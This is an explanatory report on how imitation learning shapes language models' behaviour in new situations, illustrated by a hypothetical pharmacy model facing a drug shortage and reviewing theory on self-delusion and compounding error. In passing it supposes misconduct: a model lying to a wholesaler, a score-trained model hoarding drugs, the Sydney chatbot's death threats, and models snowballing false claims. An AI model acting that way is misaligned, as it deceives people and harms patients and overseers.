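# Learning to act by imitating people: what training on the human record does and does not guarantee in new situations

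## What learning by imitation is, and what counts as a new situation

In imitative learning, a developer trains a system to predict what a person would do in a given situation, then has the system do what it predicts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out this way. Engineers train them on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and the models then produce text of their own. The people whose behaviour the system learns to predict are its demonstrators, and the traces they left are the human record. The trained system is an imitator when it acts on its predictions. Researchers disagree about what happens when an imitator meets a situation that the record does not contain.

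Suppose a developer trains a model on several years of transcripts in which hospital pharmacists answer doctors, check doses, call suppliers and decide what to do when a drug runs out. None of the transcripts includes a shortage of ifosfamide, a chemotherapy drug used in curative treatments for testicular cancer and sarcoma. In the summer of 2026, a ward asks the model what to do when seven patients need ifosfamide and the hospital has enough for four. This case is hypothetical, but the shortage is real. AJMC (2026) reported in July that the United States had 227 active drug shortages in the second quarter, and that ifosfamide had entered severe shortage after quality problems at a key supplier. The model will still produce an answer, and how far anyone should trust it depends on how the model learned to produce it.

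### From text to a base model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare word, or a comma. Given a string of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In training, a program takes a passage from the human record, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token more probable. The adjustment is meant to reduce a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

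Small predictions add up to large ones, because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A model that predicts each next token well has a good estimate of how likely a pharmacist is to write any given complete reply. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, the most basic method of imitative learning, which engineers also use for robots and self-driving cars. Here, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

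One could try to do the same job by counting how often each token follows a given string in the training data, a quantity defined in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026). The data contain thousands of cases of a stock phrase but none of the ward's message, with its seven patients and its particular drug, so a table of frequencies can't predict what comes next in that message. A trained model still gives probabilities, because its weights produce an output for any string. Newness in the literal sense, a string nobody has written before, is therefore routine for a language model and poses no special difficulty.

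Next-token prediction is the task a model is trained on, and knowing the task does not tell us how the model works internally. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this to evolution, which selected human brains for reproduction without making people think about reproduction when they do sums. The essay also cites research at the AI company Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The researchers found that the model represents quantities such as the position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates these curves to compare the quantities.

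Developers call the first and largest stage of this training pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which does little but continue text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that a base model may continue a question with another question, because questions in the training data often follow one another. Given the ward's message, a base model might well continue it with a second message from the ward.

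Post-training is everything that comes afterwards, and it usually begins with more imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same next-token training on a smaller set of chosen dialogues in which an assistant answers well. The pharmacy transcripts would most likely be used at this stage, on a base model already trained on pharmacology textbooks, patient forums and hospital novels. That wider record may contain things that none of the transcripts do.

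### Learning from scores, and planning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of imitating a demonstrator's, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not any person would have given them. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) shows that training a model to earn a reward can make it worse at predicting people, even when prediction is the task. The models had to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. When another language model graded the predictions and the grades served as the reward, the reward rose throughout training, but the models came to give lower probability to what people had really said.

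A planner starts from a desired result, uses a model of the world to predict where each available action would lead, and picks the action with the best expected outcome. It does this at the moment of choice, whereas reinforcement learning finds good actions beforehand, in training. Many systems combine the two. Both find actions by their results, and this report uses "consequentialist search" to mean choosing actions because they are expected to bring about a desired result. A planner with the goal of keeping ifosfamide in stock would compare three wholesalers, a loan from a neighboring hospital, and any other option in its world model, including some a pharmacist would never think of.

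*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pre-training, when much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pre-training. Developers have since turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of pre-trained models. In 2016, the computer scientist Yann LeCun illustrated the proportions by comparing prediction to a cake, fine-tuning to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry. The RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* still uses this comparison, but adds that for models that act as agents, reinforcement learning may now take more than a cherry's share of the computing.

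### Where an ability comes from

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of a future kind of AI that would learn as brains do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence), he based an argument about safety on this difference of method. An AI that picked actions at random would have an astronomically small chance of founding a company and running it for years, or of inventing a new scientific paradigm. If an AI can do either, something must explain how it finds the actions that work. Byrnes holds that, in practice, only consequentialist search and the imitation of skilled humans can explain it.

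In *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay from June 2025, Byrnes asks why an AI carrying out a skilful plan outputs one move and not another. For the language models of the time, the answer was almost always that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. For an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, the answer would be that the move serves a plan that past rewards made the agent pursue.

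Different sources of an ability give different grounds for expecting it, and the conduct that comes with it, to hold up in new situations. According to Byrnes's *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), ability learned by imitation should be strongest where there are human data and human concepts to learn from, and ability learned from automatically checked rewards should be strongest where such checks exist. Conduct also depends on the source. An imitator's behaviour follows the spread of human behaviour, including its faults, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score.

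One pharmacy model might learn from the transcripts, and another by trial and error, with a score for every day on which no ward went without a drug. If both gave equally sensible replies on ordinary days, those replies would not show which model was which. When ifosfamide runs short, the imitator will probably ring other hospitals and ask the oncologists to choose between patients, since that is what pharmacists do. The score-trained model might do the same, or it might order three times what it needs at the first rumour of a shortage, because its score doesn't count patients at other hospitals.

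The division is not clean, because people plan, and a model that imitates people will imitate their planning. In Byrnes's example, a base model continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. If the model has tools, the same continuation becomes an action with a goal. Byrnes still attributes this to imitation because the goal came from the human record. A language model can therefore pursue goals without any reinforcement learning, so the division depends on where a system's pursuit of goals comes from.

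Readers of the February essay also doubted that the list of two was complete. One pointed out that people learn a lot from surprising observations, which looks like neither copying nor pursuing a result. *Foom & Doom 2* suggests a reply. Someone who sees Ahmed queue and come away with ice cream learns where the queue leads, but that knowledge alone gives them no reason to join it. Surprises improve a system's picture of the world, but something else still has to select the action. This seems right, though it supports the claim that there are two ingredients, which developers can mix in any proportion, better than the claim that there are two types of machine.

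Some training methods are hard to classify as either imitation or reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model writes out a chain of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text, and earns a reward if the prediction matches. The prediction has to match the human text, but the reasoning doesn't. Distillation, by contrast, trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher model. If the teacher owes its skill to reinforcement learning, the student indirectly does too, and Byrnes would classify the student's skill that way even though the student was trained only by imitation.

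### Three ways for a situation to be new

If nearly every prompt is literally new, a more useful measure is coverage, the extent to which the situations an imitator will meet were also likely in the human record. Coverage can fail for quite different reasons.

Often the elements of a situation are familiar and only their combination is new. The transcripts may contain shortages of other cancer drugs, questions about ifosfamide doses and disputes over which patient goes first, but not all of these at once. The possible responses are also well known. *Perceptions, attitudes and experiences of hospital pharmacists working in the private sector*, a national survey in Lebanon, found that 97.2% thought alternative drugs an effective answer to shortages, 88.9% thought the same of lower doses, and about half considered rationing. An imitator that has learned how these responses depend on the circumstances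 could combine what it has learned to respond to the new situation.

An imitator can also create new situations through its own mistakes. If the model misstates the strength of a vial early in a long exchange, every later sentence builds on that figure. The conversation soon resembles nothing in the transcripts, because competent pharmacists seldom made such mistakes and so left few examples of recovering from them. Rohatgi and colleagues give the standard illustration, a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road. Each small deviation gives the car a view of the road that careful drivers rarely recorded, which makes the next deviation more likely. The danger grows with the length of the task, so a model that manages a month of orders is more likely to drift than one that answers a single question.

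Other situations call for concepts or powers that no recorded person had. In the discussion under the February essay, Byrnes imagines competent adults from a century before linear algebra who have to invent it. They would need matrices, rank, determinants, eigenvectors and many other concepts, each of which depends on the others, and no record from their time shows anyone using them. The equivalent for the pharmacy would be a drug shortage that could end only if someone discovered a new way to make the drug. A situation can also involve new powers without new concepts. If the same model were installed in every hospital in a country, and could see all their stocks at once and move vials between them in seconds, it would hold a position that no pharmacist has ever held. A developer could ask a pharmacist what to do with a new mixture or after a slip, but in these situations the pharmacist would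 have no practice to report.

The line between a new mixture of ideas and a new concept is blurry. A commenter on Byrnes's July essay observed that mathematical discoveries often consist of one small idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes agreed for small enough steps, but contrasted them with the two centuries of accumulated ideas that led to the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures in modern number theory.

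### Competent and benign

"A good decision" can mean two things. A decision is competent if it achieves its purpose, for example by providing the right substitute at the right dose in time. It is benign if it does not deceive or harm people. A model that divides the ifosfamide perfectly after lying to the wholesaler about how many patients it has is competent but not benign. If a model is open and trying to help but proposes the wrong dose, it is benign but not competent. Evidence that a system is competent is therefore weak evidence that it is benign, and vice versa.

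Demonstrators fall short on both counts, and a faithful imitator copies their failings. In the Lebanese survey, 77.7% of the pharmacists reported possible medication errors when they used alternatives. *Drug supply shortages and their perceived consequences for patients*, a study of German and Austrian physicians, notes that errors are more common when prescribers switch to drugs they know less well. On benign conduct, Byrnes cites the 2023 Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which made death threats. Byrnes says that its developers had used only imitation, with no reinforcement learning, and that its misbehaviour had "a very human flavor of craziness".

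A single situation can also be new in one respect and familiar in the other. For the model that controls every hospital's stock, the arithmetic of dividing up vials is routine, but the temptation that comes with such control is new. The transcripts don't show how a pharmacist would respond to it.

Researchers disagree about whether an imitator of humans would be safe and how capable it could become. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who study the theory of learning agents, hold that a good enough imitator is safe, in the sense that its conduct is benign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, holds that a system can become very good at predicting humans without having similar abilities or aims. Byrnes rejects Yudkowsky's argument as applied to present language models, but argues in the February essay and in *You can't imitation learn how to continual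 learn*, from March 2026, that imitation cannot make a system competent far beyond the human record, and that any system that gets there will have used consequentialist search.

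## How a prediction of behaviour becomes an action

A language model outputs probabilities, and an ordinary program turns them into behaviour by running a loop. The program gives the model its context, which is all the text so far: the developer's instructions, the ward's message, and whatever the model has already written in reply. The model returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) writes this step as sampling from a categorical distribution. The program adds the token to the end of the context and calls the model again. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes this loop as continuing until the program draws an empty token, which marks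 the end of the reply.

A developer needs little extra software to turn a model's text into actions. The program running the model can watch for text in a certain format, such as an order addressed to a wholesaler, then send the order and add the wholesaler's reply to the context. The model does the same computation whether its text is only displayed or also sent as an order, and the software around it determines which happens.

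### Sampling and temperature

Suppose a ward orders ifosfamide without stating the dose. From the transcripts, the model predicts that a pharmacist would ask for the dose 70% of the time, refuse the order 25% of the time and approve it 5% of the time. Assume for simplicity that each reply is one token. A program that samples from these probabilities will approve the order in about 5 runs out of 100. If twenty such orders arrive in a month, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A program that always takes the most likely option will ask for the dose every time, so it will never approve or refuse such an order.

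Sampling reproduces the demonstrators' whole range of behaviour, including their rare lapses. Always taking the most likely option produces behaviour more uniform than that of any real group of pharmacists, and sometimes more competent. Developers can choose a point between the two with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

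| Temperature | Ask for the dose | Refuse | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 32.0% | 14.3% |

Real replies contain many tokens, and temperature works on each token separately, so a low temperature can favour a less common kind of reply. Suppose pharmacists who ask for the dose open their reply with four different words, equally often, while those who refuse always begin with "No". Each of the four openings has a probability of 17.5%, and "No" has 25%. A program that always takes the likeliest token will refuse every time, although asking was almost three times as common.

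The figures also leave open why some pharmacists approved the order. One pharmacist in twenty may be careless, or all of them may be careful and the 5% may be cases where the pharmacist had already seen the dose on the patient's chart. The transcripts contain the same words either way, and an imitator that samples "approved" has not seen any chart.

Few developers give the public a base model sampled in this way. Further training can make a model less accurate at predicting people, as it did in the dialogue experiment. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found a similar loss on arbitrary documents in models trained on human feedback. They suggest this happens because such a model keeps a long answer coherent by following an implicit blueprint, which makes what comes next less random. Acting well over many steps may therefore require some loss of predictive accuracy.

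### Byrnes's contrast with brains

In this loop, the system uses the same numbers to predict what a person would write and to choose what it writes itself. Byrnes finds this much stranger than most people do, and argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pre-training "magically transmutes observations into behavior". When the next letter in the training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same context. A brain has no such direct route. Someone who watches another person learns to predict sights and sounds, but acts by sending motor commands to their own arms and mouth, and there is no simple way to translate those predictions into commands.

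Byrnes argues that people imitate each other because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire comes from the brain's own reward signals. A teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if their hero does it, and less likely to if a classmate they despise does. A base model copies both the hero and the classmate, and has no motive for copying either.

Byrnes also makes the point by comparing a language model with a person, Alice. If a model is pre-trained on output X in context Y, it will start to produce X in context Y. But if Alice hears Bob say X in context Y, she may just ask him what he is talking about. Learning to predict what Bob would say is useful to her, and she can do it without acquiring any tendency to say it herself. Byrnes thinks a module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's remarks would slow her learning.

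A critic replied that humans do learn from imitation, mostly without noticing, and that language models do more than parrot, since training on random code repositories improves them in all kinds of other contexts. This is a fair point about how useful human data can be to a learner, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's description of the mechanism. Something in Alice still determines whether her prediction of Bob affects what she does, and the bare sampling loop has no part that does this.

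Another commenter cited the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who holds that children absorb many of their mental tools from their culture. The commenter suggested that if infants learn this way, without reward, that hidden objects still exist, they might learn kindness the same way. Byrnes answered that newly hatched chicks behave as if hidden objects persist, even when they have never met another animal. He added that there is no culture where people are kind merely because it has never occurred to them to be otherwise. The commenter gave up the general claim but kept the smaller claim that early imitation might shape the social drives themselves, and Byrnes's examples do not rule this out.

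Byrnes also thinks "hallucination" is a good name for a model's invented book titles, although many people would prefer "confabulation", because a base model's output is roughly a prediction of its input. When a commenter objected that people hallucinate too, Byrnes replied that someone who hears a voice saying "you are Jesus" does not start saying it to everyone else.

He cautions that training data differ systematically from human behaviour, since much of the data is fiction or bulk files that no one wrote as a response to anything. The record that the loop turns into action is therefore a skewed sample of what people do.

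### Active inference

One school of neuroscience holds that brains, too, act by predicting. On this theory, a brain only ever reduces prediction error, even when it moves a hand. Joey Marcellino raised the theory in the comments on Byrnes's essay, citing Andy Clark's book *Surfing Uncertainty*.

The theory is known as active inference, and its leading figure is the neuroscientist Karl Friston. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) notes that the nerve fibres running down from the motor cortex resemble the connections that carry predictions backwards through the visual system, which would be odd if the fibres carried commands. It concludes that they carry predictions of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving.

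*Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) describes how such a prediction could move an arm. The brain predicts the signals the muscles would send if the arm were already raised. Neurons in the spinal cord subtract this prediction from the signals the muscles are actually sending. Any difference excites a motor neuron, and the muscle contracts until its signals match the prediction. The brain's confidence in the prediction sets how strongly the muscle responds to a mismatch. The paper connects this to an old explanation of Ouija boards, in which a strong enough expectation that the hand will move causes it to move. It also acknowledges rival accounts, such as optimal control theory, in which a separate internal model computes the commands needed to reach a goal.

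Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, treat language models as an unusual case of active inference. They call each token a "micro-action", because users carry out the plans a model writes and other software runs on its output. The models of 2023 mostly lacked feedback from these actions. A living thing perceives the effects of its actions at once, whereas the effects of a model's text reached the model only when some of that text ended up in a successor's training data, perhaps a year later. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to add faster feedback for commercial reasons, and models to become more agent-like as a result. Web search already gave models a minimal form of this feedback. An agent that reads the results of its own commands gets feedback quickly, but only within its context.

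Byrnes agrees that the cortex learns by predicting what the senses will report next. This is what the Astral Codex Ten essay means by calling people next-sense-datum predictors. But in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, a critique of the wider theory behind active inference, he argues that correcting predictions to match the world and acting to make the world match predictions need different learning algorithms. After a failed prediction, sensory input shows what the right prediction was, but nothing shows which action would have worked after a failed action, so the brain has to find out by trial and reward. He also points out that people can want things they do not expect, and the reverse. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that none of his arguments is both valid and strong. Supporters of active inference define a goal as a probability distribution over future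 observations, so wanting is, in their technical sense, a kind of prediction.

The dispute about brains remains open, but Byrnes's contrast does not depend on its outcome. Suppose Alice does raise her arm by predicting the feeling of a raised arm. That prediction is about her own muscles. When she sees Bob raise his arm, she learns what Bob will do and how it will look, but she forms no expectation about her own muscles unless something else makes her expect to copy him. So even on Friston's theory, a brain has separate channels for its own movements and other people's. A base model has a single channel, in which its own words and the words of strangers are the same kind of thing. Kulveit and colleagues also notice this, and liken it to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences.

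### When an imitator takes its own action as evidence

Having only one channel causes a specific error when the demonstrator knew something that the imitator cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, works out this error mathematically.

Ifosfamide can harm the kidneys. Suppose that half of the patients have healthy kidneys (state A) and half have damaged ones (state B), and that the pharmacist can see the test results on a screen that the transcripts do not record. In state A the pharmacist gives the full dose (action A) 90% of the time, and in state B the reduced dose (action B) 90% of the time. Someone who reads the transcripts and sees a full dose can correctly infer a good deal about the patient:

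P(state A | action A) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now the model takes over the pharmacist's job. It cannot see the screen, so it correctly gives each dose a probability of 50%, and the program happens to draw the full dose. Once the words "full dose" are in the context, the model treats them as the choice of someone who had seen the results, because in training they always were. Its probability that the kidneys are healthy jumps to 90%, when it should have stayed at 50%, because a random draw carries no information about the patient. The model may well go on to write that the patient's kidney function is normal.

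This false confidence can grow with later decisions, even though no one has looked at the screen. If a second decision depends on the kidneys in the same way, the model has an 82% chance of choosing the option for healthy kidneys, instead of 50%. If it does, the probability it assigns to healthy kidneys rises to almost 99%.

The model predicts the pharmacist's behaviour perfectly throughout, so a larger model or more transcripts would not help correct this fault. The self-driving car's drift is different, because better prediction of the driver does reduce it.

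Feedback from the world can be too weak to correct such an error. Ortega and colleagues showed this with a five-armed bandit, a set of five slot machines of which one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their demonstrator knows which machine is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any given rival, by 0.6/0.1, or six. The loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or one third. The odds therefore double, and the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In one run of twenty rounds, the imitator played a bad machine nineteen times and won five times. Another run also ended on a bad machine, and a third found the good one.

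### The remedy

The cure on paper is to leave one factor out of the calculation. Ortega and colleagues treat each of the system's own actions as an intervention, a term from the mathematics of causation for setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. They write this with the operator "do":

P(state A | do(action A)) = P(state A) = 0.5

The system still learns from what happens after it acts, but not from the fact that it acted. On the slot machines, a loss now cuts the odds to a third, as it should, and all three runs with this correction settled on the best machine. Ortega and colleagues compare the correction to how brains seem to handle movement. When the motor system signals the muscles, it also sends a copy of the signal to the sensory system. The sensory system can then discount the sensations that the movement causes, which may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

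Engineers can't correct a language model by deleting a factor from an equation, so the correction has to come from training. In the procedure proposed by Ortega and colleagues, the system acts first, and then a demonstrator who can see the hidden state reveals what they would have done at that point. The penalty depends on the probability the system gave to the demonstrator's action, but the system's own action stays in the history. Over many rounds, the system learns not to treat its past actions as evidence about the hidden state, because they reveal nothing about it. This is still imitation, since a demonstrator supplies every correct answer.

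Recordings alone cannot provide this training. If the imitator chooses the full dose where the recorded pharmacist chose the reduced one, the rest of the transcript no longer fits. Switching to another transcript that begins with a full dose would not help, because it probably concerns a patient with healthier kidneys. A hospital would need pharmacists with access to the test results to comment on the model's own conversations. Chat systems mark each turn as the user's or the assistant's, which lets a model identify its own words, but the model will still learn to treat the assistant's turns as informed if people who had seen the results wrote those turns in the training examples.

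A simpler remedy is to give the model more information. Ortega and colleagues note that the error becomes negligible when the observations reveal enough about the hidden state. If the hospital puts the kidney results into the prompt, a random choice of dose can no longer distort the model's estimate of the patient's kidney function.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested another remedy by training a model further on its own attempts. They first trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on games in which experts opened a padlock with fifteen switches. The first ten settings were the same in every game, but the last five varied and only the experts knew them. The trained model predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses, as it always had for the experts. Further training on its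 own games, with the failures labelled as failures, cut the researchers' measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened hardly changed, from 16% to 17%, because the model still lacked the code.

Douglas and colleagues also found a related fault, which concerns future actions. In one of their games, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two thirds of all winners started with a heart. A perfect predictor of these players, asked to play as a winner would, therefore opens with a heart two times out of three. It avoids the best opening because the players in its data usually failed to follow a diamond with two more, although the predictor itself would have done so. Douglas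 and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games removes this excessive caution in the limit. This method is a form of reinforcement learning, because it selects actions by their results.

### Evidence from language models

Ortega and colleagues predicted this kind of self-delusion in language models, and Douglas and colleagues give an example of how it might happen. A model without the answer may guess "Maxwell" when asked who wrote a research paper. Once that name is in its context, the model continues as a writer who had looked up the author would, producing text that supports the guess.

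*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found behaviour of this kind in ChatGPT and GPT-4, which often gave a wrong answer first and then supported it with false claims. When the researchers presented the claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Much of the false support was therefore not due to ignorance. This could look like dishonesty to a user, but a model will produce the same claims if it merely continues its own text the way an informed writer would.

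More recent measurements show that the effect persists and can be stronger in larger models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim as if it followed a supported one. In the largest, the ratio was 2.85. Part of the effect arises because some topics are harder than others, but when the researchers controlled for that, the ratio still rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the largest.

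*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma2 models on a ten-armed bandit, a close parallel to the slot machines. The model with 2 billion parameters became more likely to choose an action the more often it appeared in the context, even if its rewards were low, which the researchers attribute to pre-training on recorded text. The model with 27 billion parameters largely avoided this. That seems to conflict with the Qwen3 result, but the two tasks differ in a way that matters on Ortega's account. A bandit gives a reward after every move, and a larger model may simply make better use of that feedback, whereas a model writing out a string of facts gets none.

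These findings fit the theory but don't prove that it gives the right cause, since a model might also repeat errors because it has learned that texts tend to stay consistent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, came closer to isolating a cause. They gave models a table of words and numbers, asked them to keep a running total as words came in, and then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the same later turn, and larger models were no less prone to this. The hidden state here may be the skill of whoever is doing the sums, since in human text a page full of mistakes usually has a careless author who goes on to make more.

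Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier errors did not affect "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train these models heavily by reinforcement learning on their own outputs, roughly as Douglas and colleagues recommend, though the extra reasoning may also help by itself. This protection does not always hold. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), a wrong draft in the context usually still made models do worse on an arithmetic puzzle, even when they had correctly stated that the draft was wrong. Nemotron models did better, sometimes even better than with no draft. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers from earlier turns can influence even models that were confident at first. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem without such errors barely predicted its accuracy with them, while the two were more closely related for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

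*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested whether adding made-up mistakes and corrections to the training text would fix this problem. The artificial errors closely matched the ones the models really made. The models learned to recognise the artificial errors, but they recognised and corrected errors in their own output at much lower rates. This agrees with Ortega's argument that a fixed set of examples is not enough. In the pharmacy example, years of excellent transcripts would leave the fault in place, and removing it would take training on conversations in which the model itself had chosen the doses.

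## What can be proved about an imitator

Suppose a hospital tests its pharmacy model on transcripts held out of training, and the model departs from the pharmacist's choice in 1% of decisions. The hospital wants to know how much harm that rate of disagreement could lead to once the model makes the decisions itself for a month. Researchers have proved several upper limits on this harm. Nearly all of them compare the imitator with its demonstrator, so at best they show that the model will do about as well as the pharmacists, however good or bad the pharmacists are.

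### Compounding error

The usual starting point is a theorem from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let T be the number of decisions in a task, and let e be the imitator's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator reached. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, then over the whole task

expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + T² × e

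T appears twice in the bound. The chance that the imitator makes a mistake somewhere along the demonstrator's path is at most T × e. That mistake may lead to situations that no demonstrator recorded, where e no longer limits the error rate, so the imitator might get every remaining decision wrong and make up to T mistakes in total.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, an imitator whose errors are independent has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of making no mistakes. The bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total cost of a hundred decisions cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the theorem rules nothing out. The bound is informative only for tasks shorter than 1/e decisions. For a task of ten decisions, it limits the extra cost to 1 out of a possible 10. To get the same limit of 1 for a task of a hundred decisions, the hospital would need a model that errs once in ten thousand decisions.

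In the worst case error does grow this way, so the bound is not an artefact of a crude proof. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. One slip makes every later prediction wrong until a second slip happens to cancel it. With an error rate of 1% and a hundred items, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, whereas multiplying the two gives one.

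More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game from a human player's laps. Adding laps did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the player's laps were nearly all alike and seldom showed a recovery. In a Super Mario game, they trained an imitator on the play of a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The imitator often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner never got into.

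Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The imitator acts, the demonstrator marks what they would have done in each situation that the imitator reached, and the developer adds these answers to the training data and trains again. After enough rounds, one of the resulting imitators satisfies

expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + u × T × e + a constant

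Here e is the lowest error rate that any single policy (a rule for choosing actions) available to the learner could achieve across the situations reached in training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the main term in the hundred-decision example falls from 100 to 1. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the main term again grows with the square of T. In the pharmacy, u is small for an order that someone can cancel the next morning, but it may be very large for an overdose.

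After fifteen rounds of one lap each, the kart trained with DAgger never fell off the track. With DAgger, Mario also learned to get unstuck, and he covered about 3,000 units of stages that averaged a little over 4,200 units in length.

The method covers new situations that an imitator creates through its own mistakes, because it trains on them. It can't prepare the model for a shortage that neither the pharmacists nor the model met during training. It also takes a demonstrator's time, and the work is awkward. A driver, for example, has to say how they would steer at each moment while someone else's steering moves the car. But the method does provide the kind of training that Ortega and colleagues recommended to counter self-caused delusion.

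### When long tasks carry no penalty

The quadratic bound takes a fixed error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how many recorded runs of a task an imitator needs. They study training with log loss, the same logarithmic penalty that pre-training uses. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

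shortfall in payoff ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, N is the number of policies that training can choose among, and R is the highest total payoff a run can have. The bound does not depend on T, the number of decisions in a run. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, 14,000 recorded runs keep the shortfall to about 1% of R.

The proof avoids the T² factor by considering whole runs. Log losses add up over a run, so training on one decision at a time also teaches the model which whole runs are likely. Until the imitator first departs from what the demonstrator would do, it encounters only situations the demonstrator could have encountered, so the chance of a departure somewhere in the run is the same on the imitator's own runs as on the demonstrator's. A departure lowers the run's total reward by at most R, however early it comes, so the proof does not need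 to multiply by T.

This result depends on several assumptions, the most demanding of which is realizability, meaning that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. The candidates must also use the same weights at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, there are far more candidates, and the shortfall again grows with length. If every decision has its own payoff, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

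Demonstrators who vary their choices are harder to imitate. In the worst case, the shortfall then shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs, and with a payoff at every step the learner needs on the order of T² runs. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when an expert's feedback is randomly corrupted, the number of demonstrations required can grow in proportion to T, even if the learner can ask the expert questions.

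Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no method that consults the demonstrator during training beats plain imitation on every task. These assumptions rule out much of the problem DAgger is meant to solve, because if some candidate matches the demonstrator exactly, an imitator with enough data will find it and won't drift. But they also construct tasks that meet these assumptions and where consulting the demonstrator helps a great deal. In one, the demonstrator's first move is very hard to predict, but a bad first move is easy to repair. An imitator that can consult the demonstrator only has to learn the repair, whereas one with only recordings has to learn the difficult first move.

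The experiments mostly agree with the theory. When the task was to control a walking stick figure or play an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's. In both tasks, the expert was a neural network and the imitator had the same architecture, so the imitator was able to match it. In a third task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length because longer strings require a more complicated policy.

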